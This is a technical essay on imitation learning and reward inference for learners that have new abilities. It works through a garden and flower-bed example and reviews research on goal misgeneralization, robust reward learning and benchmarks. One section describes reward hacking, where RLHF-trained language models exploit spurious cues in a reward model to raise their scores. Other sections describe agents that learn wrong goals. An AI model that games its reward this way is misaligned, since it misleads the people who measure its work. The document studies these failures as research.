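If the cart's wheels would sink in the flower bed, its detour gives no evidence about the penalty for stepping on the plants. The program then has to set that penalty without evidence, and the legged learner's choice of route depends on the value it picks.

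In Theorem 3.7, this number is part of the bias. A second wheeled learner would lose nothing by getting it wrong, because it can't enter the bed either. But the legged learner's best policy depends on it, so g⊥(P) is positive. Each new ability that lets a learner reach unfamiliar states can add to the bias in this way. Only B, the designer's assumption about how large a reward or penalty could be, limits the possible loss.

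Recordings of the gardener on foot could reduce this bias, but there may be an easier way. Suppose a strip of the same flowers grows elsewhere in the garden, on ground firm enough for the cart, and the gardener takes a longer route with the cart to avoid it. If the reward has a single weight for stepping on plants, wherever they grow, this detour is also evidence about the bed. This works only if the designer lists plants as a feature and is right that the gardener cares equally about both patches.

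## Which mistake costs more and how success is measured

A designer who can't find out whether the gardener cares about the flowers still has to choose a route for the legged learner. Going around a bed that nobody cares about wastes four moves. Crossing a bed that the gardener was protecting damages the plants, and how serious the damage is depends on the plants.

### The crossing threshold

Let p be the probability that the bed matters, estimated from the detour and from what the cart could do. If the penalty for entering the bed is 10, crossing has an expected total penalty of 2 + 10p and going round has a total penalty of 6, so the learner should cross if p is below 0.4. For an entry penalty of c, the threshold is 4/c. If c is 1,000, the threshold is 0.004, so the learner should go round even if the designer is 99% sure that the bed doesn't matter.

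If a limit must hold no matter how much a shortcut would save, breaking it effectively carries an infinite penalty. The threshold is then zero, and the learner can never take a shortcut that has any chance of breaking the limit. Almost every unfamiliar route has some chance of doing that, so a designer who wants the learner to use shortcuts has to assign a finite penalty to the harm.

The loss from needless detours also grows with each trip. Suppose the learner makes the trip 100 times, and the first crossing kills the plants, so later crossings do no further harm. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected total loss is 200 + 1,000p for crossing and 600 for going round, which brings the threshold back up to 0.4. Time can also matter more than the flowers. If each move adds a loss of 5 because the learner is carrying medicine, the total loss is 30 for going round and 20 for crossing, even if the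 bed certainly matters and the penalty is 10.

Copying can be dangerous too, because a path that suits the cart may not suit the learner. Suppose the detour runs beside a pond, and the legged learner has a 1% chance of slipping in and losing 1,000 in reward. It then loses 16 on average by going round and at most 12 by crossing, even with a penalty of 10 for the flowers. The learner should therefore cross whether or not the gardener cares about the flowers.

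### More options, larger possible losses

In most cases, though, misreading the reward can do far more harm than copying needlessly. If the reward depends only on the states the learner matches, a learner that reproduces the demonstrator's occupancy earns what the demonstrator earned, so it loses only the improvement it could have made. A learner that maximises a wrong reward can do worse than the demonstrator.

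Write J(π) for a policy's true return and Ĵ(π) for its return under the inferred reward. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the inferred one. Since Ĵ(π*) is at most Ĵ(π̂), the loss satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The loss is therefore at most twice the largest error in the return of any policy the learner could follow. New abilities give the learner more policies to choose from, so they can raise the largest error but never lower it. If the inferred reward leaves out a penalty of 1,000 for entering the bed, a cart whose wheels sink loses nothing, but the legged learner loses 996.

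This is only an upper bound, and a new ability can also make a faulty reward harmless. A learner that could jump over the flower bed would reach the gate quickly without touching the flowers.

### Goals that fitted only the training levels

The best-known experiments on misread goals used no demonstrations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the correct reward, and the agents still learned to pursue something else. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

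In one maze, agents that had learned to find a yellow line were given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. They went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. Training had twice as many chests as keys, while the test had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless, because they had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself.

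Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity in reward inference. The training levels fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end", just as the cart's detour fits both a gardener who cares about flowers and one who doesn't. A few levels that separate the two goals can help a lot. Agents went for the coin much more often when 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of each level and agents learned to collect coins anywhere. The maze needed more variety, because agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading there until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around it.

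Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent agent, because it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states rather than just causing accidents. Their experiments show that this failure happens but don't measure how harmful it can be, since the agents only missed coins and cheese.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training can leave an agent with a wrong goal if the levels that would expose it are rare. Suppose an agent is meant to reach the cheese, returns in each level range from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may produce it. If the cheese is away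 from the corner in 99% of levels after training, and ignoring it can lower the return by more than 0.5 in each of these, the same agent can lose more than 0.495 on average.

The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels. It looks for levels where the agent has the most *regret*, the gap between its return and the best possible return in that level. An agent that ignores the cheese then gets more and more levels with the cheese elsewhere. In theory, if an agent's worst regret is within 0.01 of the lowest achievable, its return will be within 0.01 of the best on any later mix of the same levels. In grid-world tests, training methods based on this idea were better at preventing the agent from learning wrong goals than training on random levels, though not in every case.

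The theorem assumes a reliable reward in the rare levels, which an imitation learner doesn't have. A designer can easily simulate a garden where the shortest route crosses flowers, but the simulator won't provide the gardener's penalty for crossing them.

### Exploiting an inferred reward

Inferring the reward adds another way to fail, called *reward hacking*, because the policy can find behaviour that the reward scores too highly. This also happens in language models trained with human feedback. A reward model learns to predict people's preferences from their comparisons of answers, and the language model is trained to score well on it. *IR3* (2026) describes language models that raise their scores by exploiting spurious cues without giving better answers.

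IR3 uses reward inference to diagnose the problem. It collects answers to the same prompts from a model before and after this training, infers a reward that would explain the difference, and scores how much each feature of that reward contributes to hacking. A designer could similarly infer a reward from the legged learner's routes and check whether that reward penalises stepping on plants. This would work only if the learner had a reason to step on flowers on some of those routes. Otherwise its behaviour would be as ambiguous as the cart's.

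A learner with a correct reward can still cause harm if it plans with a wrong model of its own dynamics. *Model exploitation* occurs when one policy looks better than another in the model but does worse in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that for every such case, some wrong reward would allow reward hacking in the real environment. For example, a simulator might wrongly predict that a legged robot can step between the flowers without crushing them. The robot would then trample the bed even with the right penalty, just as it would if the penalty were missing.

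Villin and colleagues found that a reward inferred in one environment can transfer worse than a policy copied in the same environment, which is still the clearest warning for imitation.

### Preparing for the worst compatible reward

When several rewards explain the recordings, most methods in effect pick one and treat it as the truth. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead proposes choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all rewards that fit the recordings. For a learner with new dynamics, the loss is its regret in the new environment.

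Suppose the cart's wheels sink and the penalty for the bed is either 0 or 10. The table gives the legged learner's regret.

| Learner's behaviour | No penalty | Penalty of 10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Goes round | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Crosses at random 40% of the time | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The learner does best in the worst case by crossing 40% of the time. If the largest possible penalty is c, it would cross with probability 4/c, which equals the crossing threshold. This policy is robust in terms of average regret, but a gardener who cared about the flowers would be unhappy to lose them on two days in five.

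The answer also depends on which rewards the designer considers possible. If the wheels sink, the gardener in the recording could still want someone to walk through the bed. If the designer also allows a bonus of up to 10 for entering it, going round has a worst-case regret of 14, and the best random mixture of the two routes crosses the bed 70% of the time. For this method to produce caution, the designer has to supply the knowledge that walking on flowers is more likely to do harm than good.

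Lazzati and Metelli assume that the true reward is in the set of compatible rewards, but don't need to know how likely each one is. The set can still be wrong if the designer misjudges what the demonstrator could do. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, which is a narrower problem than planning a route.

In one example, a simulated three-lane road has a ball, a square or a triangle in some places. Alice values these items at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, but the program isn't given these values. It has to estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left, using six pieces of feedback such as demonstrations and comparisons. Under the rewards compatible with that feedback, the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL reports the midpoint, 0.20, and the true difference was 0.39. The midpoint can be wrong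 by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary compatible reward could be wrong by about 1.64.

In the garden, crossing could be anywhere from 4 better to 6 worse than going round. This range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't show which policy Alice prefers. Calculating the range is useful to a designer because the program can then at least detect that the recording isn't enough to determine her preference.

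### Averaging the compatible rewards

A designer can also choose the policy with the lowest average regret over the compatible rewards. Returns are sums of rewards, so this policy is best under the average reward. If penalties of 0 and 10 are equally likely, the average penalty is 5. Crossing then lowers the return by 7, so the learner goes round. If the penalty of 10 has a 10% probability, the average is 1 and the learner crosses.

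Choosing the weights is difficult without any knowledge of the gardener. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that an apparently neutral choice can be biased. If every reward between −1 and 1 for each state-action pair is equally likely, some policies are more likely than others to be the best one. They adjust the range of rewards to remove this bias, then average the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

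For a demonstrator that always acts optimally, the rescaled average in each state it visited is 1 for the action it took and 0 for every other action. In an unvisited state, the algorithm assigns 1/A to each of the A available actions.

In the garden, the legged learner would earn 1 at every step by following the cart, the most any policy can earn, so it would go round the bed. If a learner can repeat the demonstrator's actions and pass through the same states, averaging over all compatible rewards with no other information leads it to copy the demonstrator, even when it is capable of more.

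For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, the average is log π(a | s), the same reward that AIRL's f converges to. This result requires the demonstrator to visit every state, so it doesn't apply to a bed that the cart can't enter.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the method on ten-by-ten grids where the new environment reversed the effect of each arrow command. The resulting policies looked much like those produced by matching the demonstrator's state-action occupancy as closely as possible. The policies tried to repeat the demonstrator's commands, even though "right" now moved the agent left. The main difference was that averaging treated all visited states equally, while matching gave more weight to states that the demonstrator visited often. The comparison was visual and doesn't show how well either policy performed under a demonstrator's true reward.

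### Training against several candidate rewards

Calculating the worst compatible reward is hard in a large environment. Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward, or PAGAR, approximates the search with neural networks. *PAGAR* (2023) introduced the method, and Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, develop it further. It trains two policies and a reward together, repeating these steps:

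1. The antagonist policy trains to score as well as possible under the current reward.
2. The protagonist policy, which is the one the designer will use, trains under the same reward and also learns from the antagonist's attempts.
3. The reward changes to widen the gap between the two policies' scores, but only within a set of candidates under which the demonstrations still score well.

The protagonist therefore has to perform acceptably under every candidate reward. The designer sets a tolerance, and a reward counts as a candidate if the demonstrations score within that tolerance of the best policy under that reward.

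The tolerance the designer sets determines how often the legged learner would cross rather than copy the detour. The program compares the demonstrations with the antagonist's attempts in the learner's environment, where the detour is four moves longer than necessary. Suppose the possible penalties run from 0 to 10. With a tolerance of zero, only penalties of at least 4 qualify, and the learner always goes round. With a tolerance of 1, penalties from 3 upwards qualify, and the best mixture crosses one time in seven. With a tolerance of 4, every penalty qualifies, and the learner crosses 40% of the time.

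Zhou and Li aim for an acceptable policy rather than the best one under any single reward. They call a reward aligned with the task if it scores every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. Their guarantee requires at least one aligned reward among the candidates and a safety margin under the aligned rewards. For example, suppose the best policy scores 10, scores above 9 always indicate better performance, and the worst acceptable policy scores 5. The band from 5 to 9 is wider than the band from 9 to 10, so a policy can fall slightly short of the best and still be acceptable. The guarantee also requires that some policy stay close enough to the demonstrations to do fairly well under every candidate reward. The legged learner has such a policy because it can follow the cart exactly.

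They suggest that the margin is easier to achieve in tasks with a yes-or-no outcome, such as reaching a goal while avoiding hazards. The garden is such a task, but the guarantee would be worthless there if "acceptable" meant only reaching the gate.

Zhou and Li tested PAGAR under changed conditions by taking ten demonstrations from a grid task called SimpleCrossing and training learners in two variants of that task and in a maze with four rooms. PAGAR did better than the three methods they compared it with, including Ho and Ermon's. The score was the environment's default reward, which is zero unless the agent reaches the target. The experiment is good evidence that PAGAR helps a learner reach a goal in a new layout, but it provides no evidence about limits.

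### Asking about the shortcut

The gardener could say in a few seconds whether the bed matters. If the answer is reliable, the learner crosses when the bed doesn't matter and goes round when it does, which takes an average of 2 + 4p moves plus whatever asking adds. With a penalty of 10 and p = 0.4, that is 3.6 plus the addition for asking, compared with 6 without asking, so asking is worth up to 2.4 moves. At p = 0.05, asking is worth only 0.3 moves with the same penalty, but 3.8 with a penalty of 1,000. If the learner will make the trip 100 times, one answer can serve for all of them.

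The wording of the question affects how useful the answer is. If the question is "Why did the cart go round?", the gardener may answer "Because its wheels sink", which is true but leaves out the plants. "May a robot with legs walk through the bed?" is about the decision itself, but the gardener still may not know how heavy the robot is or how much damage its feet would do.

In standard imitation learning, the learner cannot ask questions. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) contrast this with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*. In the cooperative approach, a person and a machine interact while the machine learns what the person wants. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mention work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to ask an expert for the right action.

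Asking only works if the learner can tell when to ask. A learner whose inferred reward has no term for plants will be certain that it should cross the bed. Checking for unfamiliar states is safer than relying on that certainty, because the bed is absent from the recordings whatever reward the learner infers. But a learner that asked about every unfamiliar state would ask too often, so it helps to ask only when the states lie on a route it plans to take and the rewards compatible with the recordings differ on whether that route is a good one.

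### What a task score leaves out

Most transfer experiments score the learner with a known task reward. The disabled ant earned points for running, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' learners earned them for distance, even when they lay on the floor. Zhou and Li's agents had to reach a target. If the demonstrator also wanted something the reward doesn't measure, a learner can ignore it without lowering its score.

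In many of these tests, researchers trained the simulated demonstrator on the same reward that they later used for scoring, so the score does measure the demonstrator's whole objective. This makes the tests fair, but none of these demonstrators passed up a shortcut to protect something. A method that would take such a shortcut, for example by trampling a flower bed, can therefore still get full marks.

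Chen and colleagues scored by distance from the demonstrator, which has the opposite fault of counting every shortcut as an error. In both cases, the choice of score largely determines before the experiment whether a shortcut counts as a success.

Some experiments avoid part of the problem. Villin and colleagues used random environments with rewards for every state-action pair, so a learner could lose reward by entering the wrong state along the way. Kim and colleagues penalised an ant for walking through walls, but their demonstrator and learner had the same dynamics.

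### What MAGICAL repairs

Toyer and colleagues built the MAGICAL benchmark because imitation tests often score a learner in the same setting where it saw the demonstrations. They also object that many standard tests have trivial goals, such as running forward. MAGICAL has eight tasks in which a simulated robot moves around a flat workspace, and most involve pushing coloured blocks. People recorded all the demonstrations for a task in one fixed setting. Separate test settings change the objects' positions, colours, shapes or number, or the physics.

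The results show that the usual tests can miss a lot. The table gives scores averaged over all tasks, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for doing nothing. Each run used ten demonstrations per task.

| Method | Original setting | New positions | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Ho and Ermon's method (GAIL) | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

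In some tasks, the robot made the same movement wherever the blocks were. A test in the original setting would have missed this.

MAGICAL also penalises some side effects. In one task, the robot has to push a block of the wrong colour out of its region, and it scores zero if any other block ends up out of place. But every task's score depends only on the final state, so a robot can knock a block away and put it back without losing points. A legged learner that walked through the flowers and finished at the gate would get full marks unless the score also checked the state of the plants at the end. The benchmark's formal definition does allow scores that depend on the whole run, so someone could add a task that penalises what the robot does along the way.

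However, the learner never gains a new ability. The robot has the same 18 actions in every setting, and the changes to friction and motor strength are deliberately subtle. Toyer and colleagues also chose demonstrations that rule out obvious misunderstandings, and left out test settings that would make the goal ambiguous. For example, when the task is to push a block into the top left corner, they don't randomise the block's position, because the demonstrations would also fit "push it to the opposite side". These choices are sensible for measuring whether a learner can generalise a clear goal, but they exclude cases where a demonstrator's reason for avoiding a shortcut is unclear.

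### A test with two reasons for one detour

A better test would use the same shortcut with two demonstrators, one that couldn't take it and one that could but chose not to. In the garden, the first cart's wheels sink in soil, and its gardener doesn't care about the flowers. The second cart can cross soil, but its gardener sets a penalty of 10 for entering the bed. Both carts go around the bed, and their recordings are identical. The learner has legs in both cases and should cross the bed for the first gardener but not for the second.

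No method can succeed for both gardeners from the detour alone, because it would receive the same input in both cases. The test should therefore have two rounds. In the first, the learner sees only the detour, so the result shows each method's default behavior. In the second, the learner also sees the cart drive onto bare soil elsewhere in the garden and either sink or get across. A method that uses this evidence should change its route for one gardener and not the other.

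A third gardener should have a cart that sinks and should also care about the flowers. The learner can't tell this gardener from the first in either round, so it should be able to ask, which uses one move. The table shows the regret of four possible learners in the second round, including any move used to ask.

| Learner | Cart sinks, flowers don't matter | Cart can cross, flowers matter | Cart sinks, flowers matter |
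|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes round | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Always crosses | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Crosses if the cart sinks | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Asks if the cart sinks, otherwise goes round | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers should report the columns separately, because an average would depend on how many gardeners of each kind the test included. A test with only the first gardener would favour the learner that always crosses, and experiments that score by task reward alone have roughly the same bias.

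The score has to cover the whole run and use each gardener's full reward, which is hidden from the method. The fragile object should also vary between gardens, such as flowers in one and wet cement in another, so that nobody can pass by programming the learner to avoid flowers. Some gardeners should have a penalty of only 3 for crossing the bed. If their carts can cross, they will drive through it, because that loses 5 units of reward and going round loses 6. A learner that still goes round is treating a mild preference as a ban.

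With human demonstrators, researchers wouldn't know the true reward. Before the learner runs, they could describe its body and the shortcut to each person and ask whether they would welcome the shortcut. They could also randomly assign people to a machine that can take the shortcut or one that can't, much as the infant experiments varied whether the adult's hands were free.
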